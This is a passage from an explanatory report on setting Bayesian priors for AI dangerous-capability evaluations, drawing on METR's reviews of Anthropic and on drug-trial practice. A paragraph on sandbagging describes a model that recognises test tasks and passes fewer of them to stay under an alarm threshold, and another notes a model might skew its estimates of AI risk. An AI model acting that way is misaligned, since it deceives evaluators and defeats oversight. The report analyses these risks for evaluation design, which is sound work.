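Riegler, Hellton and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, looked at the widths directly. They asked three language models for a fairly confident set of priors and a weak set, for regressions on heart disease and on the strength of concrete. The confident priors had the right sign for every coefficient. They then scored each prior by its distance from what the data alone implied, where a lower score is better and both missing the data and being needlessly wide raise the score.

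| | Claude Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro | A small ChatGPT model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, confident priors | 2.15 | 4.04 | 2.38 |
| Heart disease, weak priors | 1.07 | 1.55 | 4.19 |
| Concrete, confident priors | 1.67 | 1.09 | 22.50 |
| Concrete, weak priors | 2.47 | 2.37 | 3.73 |

The confident priors were worse in three of the six comparisons. The language models could not predict when this would happen. For heart disease, all three rated their confident set higher, at 60% to 65%. None of the priors significantly improved predictions, but both datasets were large enough to leave the priors little influence. A prior would have more influence in an evaluation with only ten attempts.

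Capstick and colleagues suggest choosing between priors with a Bayes factor, which compares how probable each prior made the observed data. Ten attempts would rarely provide enough data to make that choice. An evaluator could accept a language model's prediction of whether better tools help, and set the width of the prior from the model's errors on earlier evaluations.

### The circularity objection

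Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop where 22 experts discussed specialists, forecasters and language models as sources of estimates. The experts considered specialists the most valid source, but a scarce one. Some thought that good forecasters could match specialists on certain questions, while others doubted that this would extend to highly technical ones, such as how much an AI model helps with one step of a cyberattack. Opinions on language models were mixed. Some participants worried about the lack of evidence that they work, but there was also strong interest in finding out, because human panels are slow and expensive. Several of the paper's authors, including Murray, work at SaferAI, so the paper is not a fully independent view of the method.

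Jackson and colleagues also object that a language model estimating the risks of AI, unlike a human expert, is judging systems built much like itself. It may share their blind spots, and a more capable model might recognise that its answers affect how people treat AI models and skew those answers accordingly. Policymakers are used to relying on human experts, so they might give little weight even to a model's accurate estimates.

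The natural reply is to test language models on questions that have answers. Pass rates are ideal for this because results arrive quickly and an organiser can compare a language model's errors on its own family with its errors on other companies' models. Lorenz and Fritz ran one such test with hidden scores. Shan and colleagues ran a harder one, a small pilot with newly released systems, in which Claude barely beat a constant guess of 50%. Testing is therefore worthwhile, but the results so far do not justify giving a language model's prior much weight when the system is new.

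The reply is weaker for estimates of harm, because a good record on pass rates does not show that a language model can judge how many criminals would take up ransomware. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a risk model against randomised trials, for example by measuring how much an AI model helps novice hackers with a task and comparing the result with the panel's estimate. The laboratory trial shows why such checks are worthwhile: it found no clear benefit where most forecasters had expected a large one. But these trials are expensive, and some are impossible. Murray and colleagues point out that nobody can run a realistic trial of state hackers spying on a government.

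## When the experts are also the developers

The obvious experts to ask for a prior on an unreleased AI model's pass rate are employees of the company that trained it, and they also have the most to gain or lose from the result.

### What developers know

A developer's staff know what data the model was trained on, how its scores rose during training, and how earlier checkpoints did on similar tasks. They can also check whether the test tasks leaked into the training data. Most outsiders see little of this information, even after release.

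In autumn 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development (R&D), and Anthropic gave it access to a good deal of internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the material, which includes training metrics, benchmark scores for internal models, interviews with staff and "forecasts of a future model's metrics". Outside evaluators rely on such information even when they can run their own tests. When METR (2026) assessed the R&D abilities of Claude Mythos 5.1, it had access to the model for ten business days. It still relied mainly on background on earlier trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview, and used its own tests only as a supplement.

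People without inside information have also made large errors. METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying publicly that AI was accelerating their work. They turned out to be right, though a company trying to impress investors would have said the same thing.

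Developers can also point to their candour. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company's August 2026 report with a lot of new information, some of it alarming, that Anthropic did not have to disclose. So there are good reasons to want a developer's forecast, but they don't settle whether it should become the prior. A small example shows how much that choice matters.

### Six passes in twenty

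Suppose a developer is about to test a model on 20 dangerous tasks. Its policy sets an alarm threshold at a true pass rate of 20%. The developer's experts agree on a prior of Beta(2, 38), which has a mean of 5% and the weight of 40 attempts. Under this prior, there is a 0.2% chance that the true rate exceeds the threshold. The model then solves 6 of the 20 tasks.

| Tasks solved | Estimated pass rate, developer's prior | Chance that the true rate exceeds 20% | Estimated pass rate, uniform prior | Chance that the true rate exceeds 20% |
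|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.02% | 9% | 6% |
| 6 | 13% | 7.5% | 32% | 89% |
| 11 | 22% | 60% | 55% | More than 99.9% |

If the rule is to act once the true pass rate is more likely than not to exceed 20%, four passes are enough under the uniform prior, but 11 are needed under the developer's prior. With six passes, the choice of prior therefore decides whether anyone acts.

The first row shows how useful a developer's honest prior can be. If the true rate is about 5%, an analyst with a uniform prior would still be somewhat worried after a result of 1 in 20, and the developer's knowledge would save a lot of further testing.

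Under the developer's prior, six or more passes had only a 0.5% chance, so a check for prior–data conflict would flag the result. The 7.5% could still be reasonable if the company had already made 40 attempts under the same conditions and seen two passes, because all the results together would then be 8 passes in 60. Even so, if the true rate had stayed the same, at least six of the eight passes would fall in the second batch only about 1.3% of the time, so something probably changed between the batches. If the 40 attempts never took place and the experts simply felt that sure, the 7.5% mostly reflects their confidence. An outsider should therefore first ask to see the earlier attempts.

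If there were none, the prior must have failed at least one of the four conditions for a well-specified prior. A developer can fail each of these conditions in ways that an outside expert usually can't.

### A stake in the answer

An employee whose shares depend on a launch might deliberately give a low figure. A stake can also distort an honest answer. Someone who has spent a year making a model safe may overrate the evidence of success. SHELF's feedback stage would not catch this, because the employee would look at the fitted curve and sincerely agree with it.

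Organisers can pay experts for accuracy with a proper scoring rule, meaning one under which experts expect to do best by stating their real probabilities. The Brier score is proper. Suppose an employee privately thinks there is a 30% chance that the pass rate exceeds the alarm threshold, and will receive $1,000 minus $1,000 times the Brier score. If the employee says 30%, the expected deduction is

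$1,000 × (0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3²) = $210.

If the employee says 10%, it is $250. Honesty therefore pays $40 more, as long as nothing else depends on the answer.

Suppose the company will release the model without extra safeguards if the stated probability is 10% or lower. An expert whose real probability is 30% and whose bonus is $1,000 does better by saying 10% if they expect to gain more than $40 from the release. In general, stating r when the real probability is q reduces the expected bonus by K(r − q)², where K is the full bonus. Small distortions cost little, and moving from 30% to 25% costs only $2.50. To outweigh a gain of $10,000 from the release, the bonus for this one question would have to be $250,000.

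Scoring rules also create a bad incentive when the expert can influence the result. An employee who is unsure whether a model will solve a task can expect to lose part of their accuracy bonus whatever they forecast. If they can cut the model's token budget so far that it is certain to fail, they can forecast a zero chance of success and keep the whole bonus. They therefore have a reason to make the test more predictable, even if that makes it less informative.

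Seed questions don't solve this either, because no release depends on them. An employee could answer 20 of them honestly, earn a large weight in the panel, and then skew only the answer that a release does depend on.

It is hard to guess which way developers will shade their forecasts, because high scores help sell models but also trigger costly precautions. Anthropic has both incentives when it estimates how much AI speeds up its research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus for the company's planned share sale that its core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that it expects to lose to rivals if this fails. Investors should therefore welcome signs of acceleration, but a large enough acceleration also meets a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the company's plans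 for that point include recording critical development work, searching those records for concerning behaviour by people or AI systems, and doing ambitious security research. Adjusting every developer's forecast in the same direction would therefore make some forecasts worse.

### Colleagues with the same evidence

If ten employees agree on a pass rate of 5%, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they have read the same internal results, used the same tools and probably heard each other's opinions for months. If one is wrong, the others are likely to be wrong in the same direction.

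The effect on a panel is easy to calculate. If n equally good experts have errors with a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent experts. With a correlation of 0.6, ten colleagues are worth 1.6 independent experts, and a hundred are worth less than 1.7.

An organiser with ten colleagues on the panel would therefore gain little from inviting ten more, which would reduce the panel's typical error by about 2%. One equally accurate outsider whose errors are unrelated to theirs would reduce it by 22%, if the analyst gave that person's answer 39% of the weight. A less knowledgeable outsider, with a typical error 50% larger than an employee's, would still reduce it by 12% with the best weighting.

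When the experts are also the developers, they may all be relying on the same evidence, and SHELF's group discussion could hide this. The group has to agree on what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion, and that observer would be impressed by ten people who seem to have reached the same figure independently. The facilitator therefore has to ask where each figure came from. If all ten are based on one internal test run, the group should treat them as a single piece of evidence.

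### Control over the result

Developers who predict a pass rate can also change it in many ways, some of them innocent, whereas an epidemiologist who predicts next winter's flu cases has little influence over the number.

The company could train the model on similar tasks, which raises the score, or train it to refuse them, which lowers the score but may not reduce the model's underlying ability.

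In the earlier regression example, a model passed 10% of the time without better tools and 30% with them. If a developer forecasts 10% and then leaves out the tools, perhaps because the release schedule is tight, the result will match the forecast. Its prior will look calibrated and show no conflict with the data, but an attacker who has the tools will still succeed 30% of the time.

Under Bayes' theorem, the testers' reason for stopping does not affect the posterior, as long as they report every attempt. But a developer whose prior is already reassuring can stop almost at once. If the true pass rate is 30%, there is a 17% chance that the first five attempts all fail, and a company that stops there can report zero passes. After those five failures, the probability that the true rate exceeds 20% is still 26% under a uniform prior, but below 0.1% under a Beta(2, 38) prior.

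Developers usually set the threshold above which a pass rate counts as alarming. If the fictional company raised its threshold from 20% to 30% after seeing 6 passes in 20, the chance that the true pass rate exceeds it would drop from 89% to 55% under a uniform prior. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe". Some commitments had also weakened over time without a clear justification. Most of the researchers work at SaferAI, which campaigns for stricter risk management, but they published a reason for every score, so readers can check the scores themselves.

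The model itself can also distort a result. Stelling and colleagues mention that an AI system might conceal dangerous capabilities during tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose a model passes 30% of tasks in ordinary use, but recognises half of the test tasks as tests and passes only 6% of those. Its measured pass rate will be 18%, just below the alarm threshold. Likewise, on a test of harmful requests, a model that behaves better when it recognises the test would look safer than it is.

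Comparing the prior with the data may never reveal this kind of error. If the company's experts based their expectations on earlier tests in which the model also held back, they would correctly predict a result of about 18% but still be wrong about the model. Someone needs to look directly for signs that the model recognized the test, for instance in its written reasoning.

### Results that stay inside the company

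The remaining condition is an adequate statistical model. The binomial likelihood in these examples assumes that the published run is an ordinary one. A company that picks which run to publish violates that assumption, even if every number it reports is true.

Suppose the true pass rate is 30% and a single run has 20 equally hard tasks. The chance that the model solves four or fewer is 24%. If the company makes three runs and publishes only the lowest score, the chance that the published score is four or fewer rises to 56%. An analyst who saw a published score of four and didn't know about the other runs would estimate a pass rate of around 20%. Knowing about all three, the analyst could correct for the selection and estimate about 28%, since at that rate the lowest of three runs averages four passes.

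Companies have ordinary reasons for not publishing a run, such as a software crash or a mistake in a task. A log of every run, with the reason for each unpublished one, would let outsiders judge these reasons without seeing the tasks.

### What Anthropic's record shows

Developers rarely publish predictions of their own safety evaluation results, so there is little direct evidence of how well they predict them. Google DeepMind's 2024 forecasts for its own dangerous-capability tests are an exception. Anthropic has published more than most developers about how it judges its own progress, and METR has examined some of those judgements. These judgements concern AI's effect on research rather than pass rates, so they can show how self-assessment goes wrong without proving that a developer's priors are biased.

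Anthropic has surveyed its staff about how much its models help them. *wunan's shortform* relays a critic's account of one of the company's system cards, in which heavy users reported a median speed-up of 2x and a mean of more than 3x. The gap suggests that a few people gave very large figures. The critic suspected that the numbers were inflated. METR's trial lends this some support, since the experienced programmers in it misjudged how AI affected their own speed.

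Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also used a staff survey as part of its case that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating R&D. In a review published in May, METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative answer. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR adds that the report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including the survey itself.

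METR still agreed with the report's conclusion because it had its own test results for Opus 4.6 and nobody had publicly reported that the model could automate a key field of research. METR would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. A developer can therefore reach the right conclusion about its model through a poor argument, which is one reason to elicit experts' evidence along with their estimates.

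In the public version of its August 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

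The factor of two matters because it is the threshold in Anthropic's policy. If someone's uncertainty about the speed-up is a bell curve centred on 1.97 with a standard deviation of 0.3, they would put the chance of exceeding two at 46%. Anthropic believed the estimate was probably too high, which would lower that chance, but hardly to the near-zero that "not yet" suggests. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. Anthropic could have avoided the problem by publishing a median and quartiles.

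In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

Anthropic then announced in November that it had met the threshold. Its policy applies if the company observes or expects a year of progress at twice the baseline rate, and if AI could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. In its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 10 November, Anthropic said it based this decision on its expectations for future models and its general pace of progress, not on anything it had seen current models do. A day earlier, in the system card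 for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain.

This is a rare public case of a developer acting on something like a prior, and it acted cautiously. Such a rule is sensible because, as Zinner points out, faster progress shows up in benchmark scores only after the research behind them is over. Anthropic had admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had noticed such an acceleration only afterwards. But the company did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when, so outsiders cannot later check whether the forecast was accurate.

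METR's broader assessment, published five days before the filing, does give figures, which Brinsa summarises. Most of the METR team thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times would not have surprised them. The team attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI. In the main benchmark analysis, the rate of improvement had risen by a factor of 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8). Different assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so even people with the internal data had to rely heavily on judgement.

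In informal Slack polls, the company's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. It doesn't directly contradict the factor of two, because an engineer who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run. But an analyst who used individual speed-ups as a prior for the company's rate of progress would be misled, and polling more employees would only make the estimate of individual speed-ups more precise.

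Readers cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". People worried about a race between AI companies have reason to take that concern seriously. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The redacted material included forecasts for future models, the closest thing in this record to a developer's prior.

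### What outside access can fix

One response is to let outsiders see more. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and the time allowed for testing. It combines the first two into three levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
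|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send prompts and read the outputs | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| 2 | Some internals, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in capability |
| 3 | Everything, including the ability to fine-tune the model | Comprehensive | A step change, or a release that depends on the results |

Charnock and colleagues argue that more access would help evaluators find more dangerous capabilities, and would also reduce false alarms, since evaluators could repeat tests and fix errors. More access would also make it harder for a developer to pick its best runs. Seeing a model's written reasoning can help evaluators tell whether it refused a task or couldn't do it, which is also relevant to models that hold back. Evaluators often have little time; AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet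 4.5.

Access to the model and access to information address different parts of the problem. If outsiders run the test, the developer no longer controls how much effort goes into it or when it stops, though it still controls the training. Outsiders who supply a prior mostly need information. They need the scores of earlier checkpoints but not the model's internals. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 using ordinary access to the model and some information from Anthropic. It referred readers to its larger assessment for a broader picture based on much more internal information. METR had neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models for that assessment.

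More access also carries risks for the developer. Outsiders could leak trade secrets or ways to get around a model's safeguards, and an evaluator who works for several companies could pass know-how from one to another. Supervising evaluators also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think confidentiality agreements, restricted accounts and a dedicated contact person could probably deal with most of these problems, as they do in other industries. Their argument is weaker for the forecasts that Anthropic redacted, because the information itself is sensitive and readers cannot unlearn it.

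Evaluators with access are not fully independent either. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary on Mythos 5.2 before it appeared in the system card, although METR approved the final text. For a review of a different part of the August risk report, Anthropic could veto publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company made no redactions and that none of their conclusions changed. They expected later work to have different terms. Anthropic also controlled which evidence from the larger assessment the public could see, although METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions.

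Developers could also build in more independence by involving internal auditors. Seven of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero on this measure. An internal auditor could see everything the forecasters see, but would still work for the company.

In a practical division of labour, the developer would contribute evidence to the dossier but take no part in setting the prior. Its staff would present their internal results to an outside panel, answer questions and leave before the panel made its judgements. They would also give the evaluator a sealed forecast. After the run, the evaluator would publish the posteriors from the panel's prior and from a uniform prior side by side, and report how accurate the sealed forecast was.

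Sealed forecasts would work even when their contents must stay secret. METR has already seen Anthropic's predictions for a future model. Once that model exists, METR could report how many results fell inside the predicted ranges, and whether the misses were mostly high or mostly low, without revealing any metric. It would take several models to learn much from this.

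## What drug development does with priors from interested parties

Drug companies also forecast the results of tests on their own products, and some have used SHELF to do it for years. Most of these forecasts help the company decide what to do next. A company faces much stricter demands if it wants to use a prior to persuade a regulator that its drug works.

### SHELF at GlaxoSmithKline

*Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* (Dallow, Best and Montague, 2017) reports that GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) ran more than 30 SHELF sessions in 2015 and 2016. Best's later tutorial, *Use of Informative Priors in Model-Informed Drug Development*, puts the total above 60.

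GSK mainly uses the resulting priors to calculate assurance, the probability that the next trial will succeed given what the experts believe about the drug. In an example from Best, a trial has a 90% chance of success if the drug has the effect the planners hope for. But the experts think there is a 20% chance that it has no effect and a 35% chance that it has only half the hoped-for effect. Averaging over their beliefs cuts the probability of success to 54%. GSK's investment boards see this figure along with the prior behind it.

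Many of GSK's experts have a stake in the answer, because they work on the drug or treat patients who badly need it. Dallow and colleagues expect some unconscious bias from such people, and found that when data are scarce, experts can describe the effect they want instead of the one they think is likely. GSK therefore records conflicts of interest, tries to include some experts from outside the project, and shows everyone how often drugs at the same stage succeed. Anyone who thinks their own drug is more likely to succeed than that has to explain why.

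Company experts can be less optimistic than a statistical model. For a combined rhinitis drug, six experts agreed on a prior that implied a 55% chance of success in the next trial, while a model based on earlier trials implied about 80%. The team chose to run its two large trials staggered rather than in parallel. Dallow and colleagues call the model over-optimistic, but the experts' greater caution doesn't by itself show that they were right.

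O'Hagan's groups have always agreed on a distribution, but GSK's have not always done so. In a session on a rare disease, one outside doctor warned that colleagues eager to enrol people might briefly cut patients' usual treatment so that they had enough flare-ups to qualify. These patients would be stable again once the trial began, leaving the drug little to improve. Another doctor expected colleagues to respect the purpose of the entry rules. The facilitator kept two separate priors. Averaging them would have hidden the flaw in the trial's design that the disagreement exposed. In Best's account of what appears to be the same trial, the probability of success was 78% under one view and 43% under the other, and GSK tightened the entry rules.

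### Novartis's asthma forecast

Novartis has published a rare comparison between a SHELF prior and later results. *Eliciting judgements about dependent quantities of interest* (Holzhauer, Hampson and colleagues, 2021) describes a four-hour workshop in July 2019 on fevipiprant, an asthma drug. All five experts worked for Novartis, and two of them, a clinician and a statistician, were on the drug's own team. The final trials had almost finished collecting data, but the experts had not seen any results.

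Novartis had set targets of at least 40% fewer asthma attacks than with placebo and a gain of at least 120 millilitres in the air patients could breathe out in one second. Earlier trials had not measured the drug's effect on moderate-to-severe attacks, but one had shown that it reduced a type of immune cell in patients' sputum. The facilitator therefore asked how much the drug would reduce attacks if it cut these cells by 65%. The group settled on a distribution with a median of 33% fewer attacks and a 90% interval from 12% to 56%. The experts then gave new medians for other reductions in the cells.

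The two effects were probably related, and SHELF has a simpler way to ask about this than Hosack's method, which uses hypothetical results. The experts judged the probability that both effects would fall on the same side of their medians, and agreed on 70%. If the relationship follows a bell curve, this implies a correlation of 0.59. Evaluators could ask the same question about pass rates with basic and full tools, where an answer of 80% would imply a correlation of about 0.8. The question is still not easy, and Novartis's experts needed it explained twice before they could answer.

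Combining these judgements with industry success rates gave a 4% probability that the drug would win approval and meet both targets. The trials then essentially ruled out both targets, and Novartis did not apply for approval in asthma. The experts had almost ruled out the breathing target but thought the target for asthma attacks reasonably possible.

Holzhauer and colleagues rightly warn against drawing strong conclusions from one example. Their benchmarks imply that about 44% of comparable drugs entering final trials do not get approved, so someone who habitually predicted failure would often seem well informed. The experts also had less reason to skew their answers than a project team asking for money, because Novartis had approved the trials four years earlier. An AI developer's forecast just before a release would be a harder test of honesty.

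### How trial leaders judge their own trials

A larger study, *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, suggests that people who run trials are too hopeful about them. Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) emailed the leaders of newly registered trials to ask for forecasts, and later compared the forecasts with what happened.

| Outcome | Trials with results | Average forecast | How often it happened |
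|---|---|---|---|
| Significant result in favour of the treatment | 104 | 60% | 43% |
| Full recruitment | 281 | 79% | 43% |
| Completion by the planned date | 536 | 72% | 13% |

The leaders' forecasts of the main result had a Brier score of 0.25, the same as answering 50% every time. They did have some useful knowledge, because in 76% of pairs of one successful and one failed trial, the leader of the successful trial had given the higher probability. An analyst could use that knowledge by lowering all the forecasts, but only after seeing enough results to know by how much.

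These answers came from a survey designed to take no more than five minutes, without SHELF's training or discussion, and only 17% of the leaders replied. Most of the trials also had no commercial sponsor, so over-optimism evidently doesn't require a financial stake.

### What the FDA asks for

In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration published draft guidance for companies that want to use a Bayesian analysis as the main evidence for a drug. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) calls it a formal shift towards accepting such analyses in pivotal trials. The comment period closed on 13 March (Big Molecule Watch, *FDA Issues Guidance on Modernizing Statistical Methods for Clinical Trials*, 2026). Penn still described the guidance as a draft on 7 October. Even the final version would not be legally binding.

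FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) asks companies to specify the full prior in the trial protocol and justify it before the trial starts. An informative prior needs a stronger case. The company should:

- explain why it can't manage without outside information;
- describe every source it used or excluded, including evidence that the drug may not work;
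- show how it avoided picking favourable studies;
- state how many patients the prior is worth;
- simulate what happens if the prior and the data conflict;
- repeat the analysis with other reasonable priors, and supply the code.

Asking how many patients' data a prior is worth can reveal surprising confidence. *Bayesian methods for the design and interpretation of clinical trials* reports that 15 experts in MYPAN, a trial in a very rare disease, agreed on a prior for the difference between two treatments that was worth data from 39 patients on each treatment. Their prior for the success rate on the standard treatment was worth data from only five patients.

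The guidance has one short paragraph on expert elicitation, which says that it may help a company decide how much weight to give earlier data, but that the company should consult the FDA before holding a session and fix the method in advance. The guidance also lists expert consensus as a possible source for a prior, but its detailed examples of informative priors use data. In one example, the final trial of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections, borrowed results from an earlier trial of the same product. A company would find it difficult to justify a prior based only on its own employees' opinion of its drug.

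The trade group BIO worries that companies could see parts of the guidance as too burdensome, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists.

### The robust mixture prior

The guidance describes several ways to limit the influence of earlier information. The simplest is to discount it by a fixed amount. In the earlier example, an AI developer's Beta(2, 38) prior left a 7.5% chance that the true pass rate exceeded the 20% alarm threshold after 6 passes in 20. If an analyst counts each of the prior's 40 imaginary attempts as a quarter of an attempt, the prior becomes Beta(0.5, 9.5) and that chance rises to about 55%.

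A robust mixture prior, which Best credits to Schmidli and colleagues (2014), makes the discount depend on the results. The analyst gives a weight w to the informative prior and the rest to a vague one, here the uniform prior. The weight is the probability, judged before the run, that the informative prior is relevant. Afterwards it becomes

w × f₁ / (w × f₁ + (1 − w) × f₀),

where f₁ and f₀ are the probabilities that the informative and vague priors gave to the observed result. The analyst also updates each prior separately in the usual way, then combines the two posteriors using the new weights.

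The developer's prior gave exactly six passes a probability of 0.32%. The uniform prior gave each of the 21 possible scores the same probability, 4.8%, or about 15 times as much. If the two priors start with equal weight, the developer's keeps

0.5 × 0.32% / (0.5 × 0.32% + 0.5 × 4.8%) ≈ 6%.

The chance that the true rate exceeds 20% is then the weighted average of the developer's figure (7.5%, with a weight of 6%) and the uniform prior's (89%, with a weight of 94%), which is 84%. The last column of the table shows how many passes in 20 are needed for that chance to exceed 50%.

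| Starting weight on the developer's prior | Weight after 6 passes in 20 | Estimated pass rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 20% | Passes needed for an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 32% | 89% | 4 |
| 50% | 6% | 31% | 84% | 5 |
| 80% | 21% | 28% | 72% | 6 |
| 90% | 38% | 25% | 58% | 6 |
| 99% | 87% | 16% | 18% | 8 |
| 100% | 100% | 13% | 7.5% | 11 |

The mixture keeps most of the benefit of an honest prior. After 1 pass in 20, the weight on the developer's prior would rise from 50% to 86%, and the chance that the pass rate exceeds 20% would be 0.8%, compared with 6% under the uniform prior alone.

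The starting weight still matters, and there is no standard value. Best's illustration of the method uses 50%, while an example in Penn's software uses 80%. A developer who could choose the weight after seeing six passes could avoid the alarm just by claiming 95% confidence in its prior, which would bring the chance down to 43%. Someone without a stake in the result therefore has to fix the weight before the run.

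That person can also calculate the weight at which the decision changes. Best did this for a respiratory drug that had been tested on 1,093 adults but only 34 adolescents. Best found that to conclude the drug helps adolescents, one would need to be about 65% confident, before seeing their results, that it works similarly in both groups. Readers could then decide whether that much confidence was reasonable. With 6 passes in 20, the AI developer would need a starting weight above 93% to avoid the alarm. Anyone who knows how often the developer's earlier forecasts were badly wrong can judge whether it has earned that much trust.

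The FDA also discusses setting the standard of proof according to how harmful each kind of mistake would be. If missing a dangerous capability is much worse than a false alarm, an evaluator might act on a 10% chance that the rate exceeds the threshold. The choice of starting weight would then matter much less, because six passes would lead the evaluator to act in every row of the table except the last, and the developer would need a starting weight of about 99.8% to avoid that.

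However, a mixture protects against a prior only when that prior conflicts with the results, so it offers little protection when the developer controls the test. If the developer stops after five failures in a row, the weight on its prior rises from 50% to 82%, and the chance that the true pass rate exceeds 20% falls to 5%. A small token budget might have caused the failures, but they still count as support for the developer's forecast.

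### Separate priors for planning and analysis

The FDA distinguishes the analysis prior, which is used in the final calculation of whether the drug worked, from design priors, which the company uses to see how a trial would perform under different assumptions. GSK's sessions mostly supply design priors. A biased design prior can waste money or make the trial too small, but it is not part of the final calculation.

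An AI developer's forecast could play the same role. Suppose an evaluator plans 20 attempts, will analyse them with a uniform prior, and will raise the alarm if the model passes four or more. If the developer's Beta(2, 38) forecast is accurate, the developer faces only a 4% chance of an alarm. But the FDA also wants companies to consider pessimistic design priors. If the true pass rate is 30%, the plan would fail to raise the alarm 11% of the time. With 40 attempts and a threshold of eight passes, that would fall to about 6%. Active Site's laboratory trial was too small partly because its planners had relied on an optimistic assumption.

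Some trials have also used experts' priors in the analysis. *The Role of Expert Judgment in Statistical Inference and Evidence-Based Decision-Making* describes a trial of a drug to prevent toxoplasmosis, an infection that threatens people with AIDS. Five experts, including a researcher who had AIDS, predicted the risk of infection or death over two years with and without the drug, and statisticians converted their answers into priors. The trial's monitoring used each expert's prior, an equal mixture of all five, and a flat prior. Readers of an AI evaluation could compare a developer's prior with an outside panel's in the same way.

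A sceptical prior reflects doubt about the claim a company wants to prove. In a drug trial, it assigns a low probability to large benefits. The FDA says that such a prior could be suitable when similar drugs have repeatedly failed, but that sceptical priors have not been standard practice.

A sceptical prior for a dangerous-capability test should favour high pass rates, because the claim to doubt is that the model can't do the tasks. Beta(4, 6), for example, has a mean of 40% and carries as much weight as ten attempts. Suppose the model fails every attempt, and the evaluator wants less than a 5% chance that the true pass rate exceeds 20%. A uniform prior requires 13 failures in a row, and this sceptical prior requires 28. The developer's prior requires none, because it put that chance at 0.2% before the test began. At AISI's price for a long run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, the 15 extra attempts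 would cost around $1,300. That is little compared with the consequences of a wrong decision about a frontier model, but a sceptical prior would also cause more false alarms.

### Where frontier evaluations differ from drug trials

Drug companies' priors operate within a system that limits what a company can do with them. Frontier evaluations have only parts of that system.

| | Drug trials | Frontier evaluations |
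|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Public registration, and a detailed protocol for the regulator | Some published methods and thresholds, but no established public register |
| Product | A fixed compound at stated doses | A checkpoint can be fixed, but tools, budgets and safeguards vary |
| Access to data | The regulator reviews the full results before approval | Outside evaluators see what the developer agrees to share |
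| Repeating the test | Takes years | Often takes days, if suitable tasks exist |

Benjamin and colleagues could show that only 13% of trials finished on time because each trial's leaders had publicly registered a completion date. Without that record, a leader could have moved the date and called the trial punctual. AI evaluators could likewise register the checkpoint, tools, token budget, number of attempts, stopping rule, alarm threshold and prior. They could keep the tasks secret and publish only a cryptographic hash of them, a short code that others could later use to check whether the tasks had changed.

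Keeping the product constant is harder. Evaluators can preserve a checkpoint, but the version people use may have different safeguards or tools. A later checkpoint may also be more capable, as happened with Claude Mythos Preview, so a prior agreed for one checkpoint can be out of date for the next.

The FDA can refuse to approve a drug if it finds the company's prior unconvincing. AISI tests AI models but does not license them, and METR depends on developers for access. Some governments can demand information about AI models, but developers generally do not have to wait for an agency to do its own analysis of the test data before releasing one. If an outside evaluator recommends a starting weight of 50% and the developer prefers 99%, the developer can usually ignore the advice.

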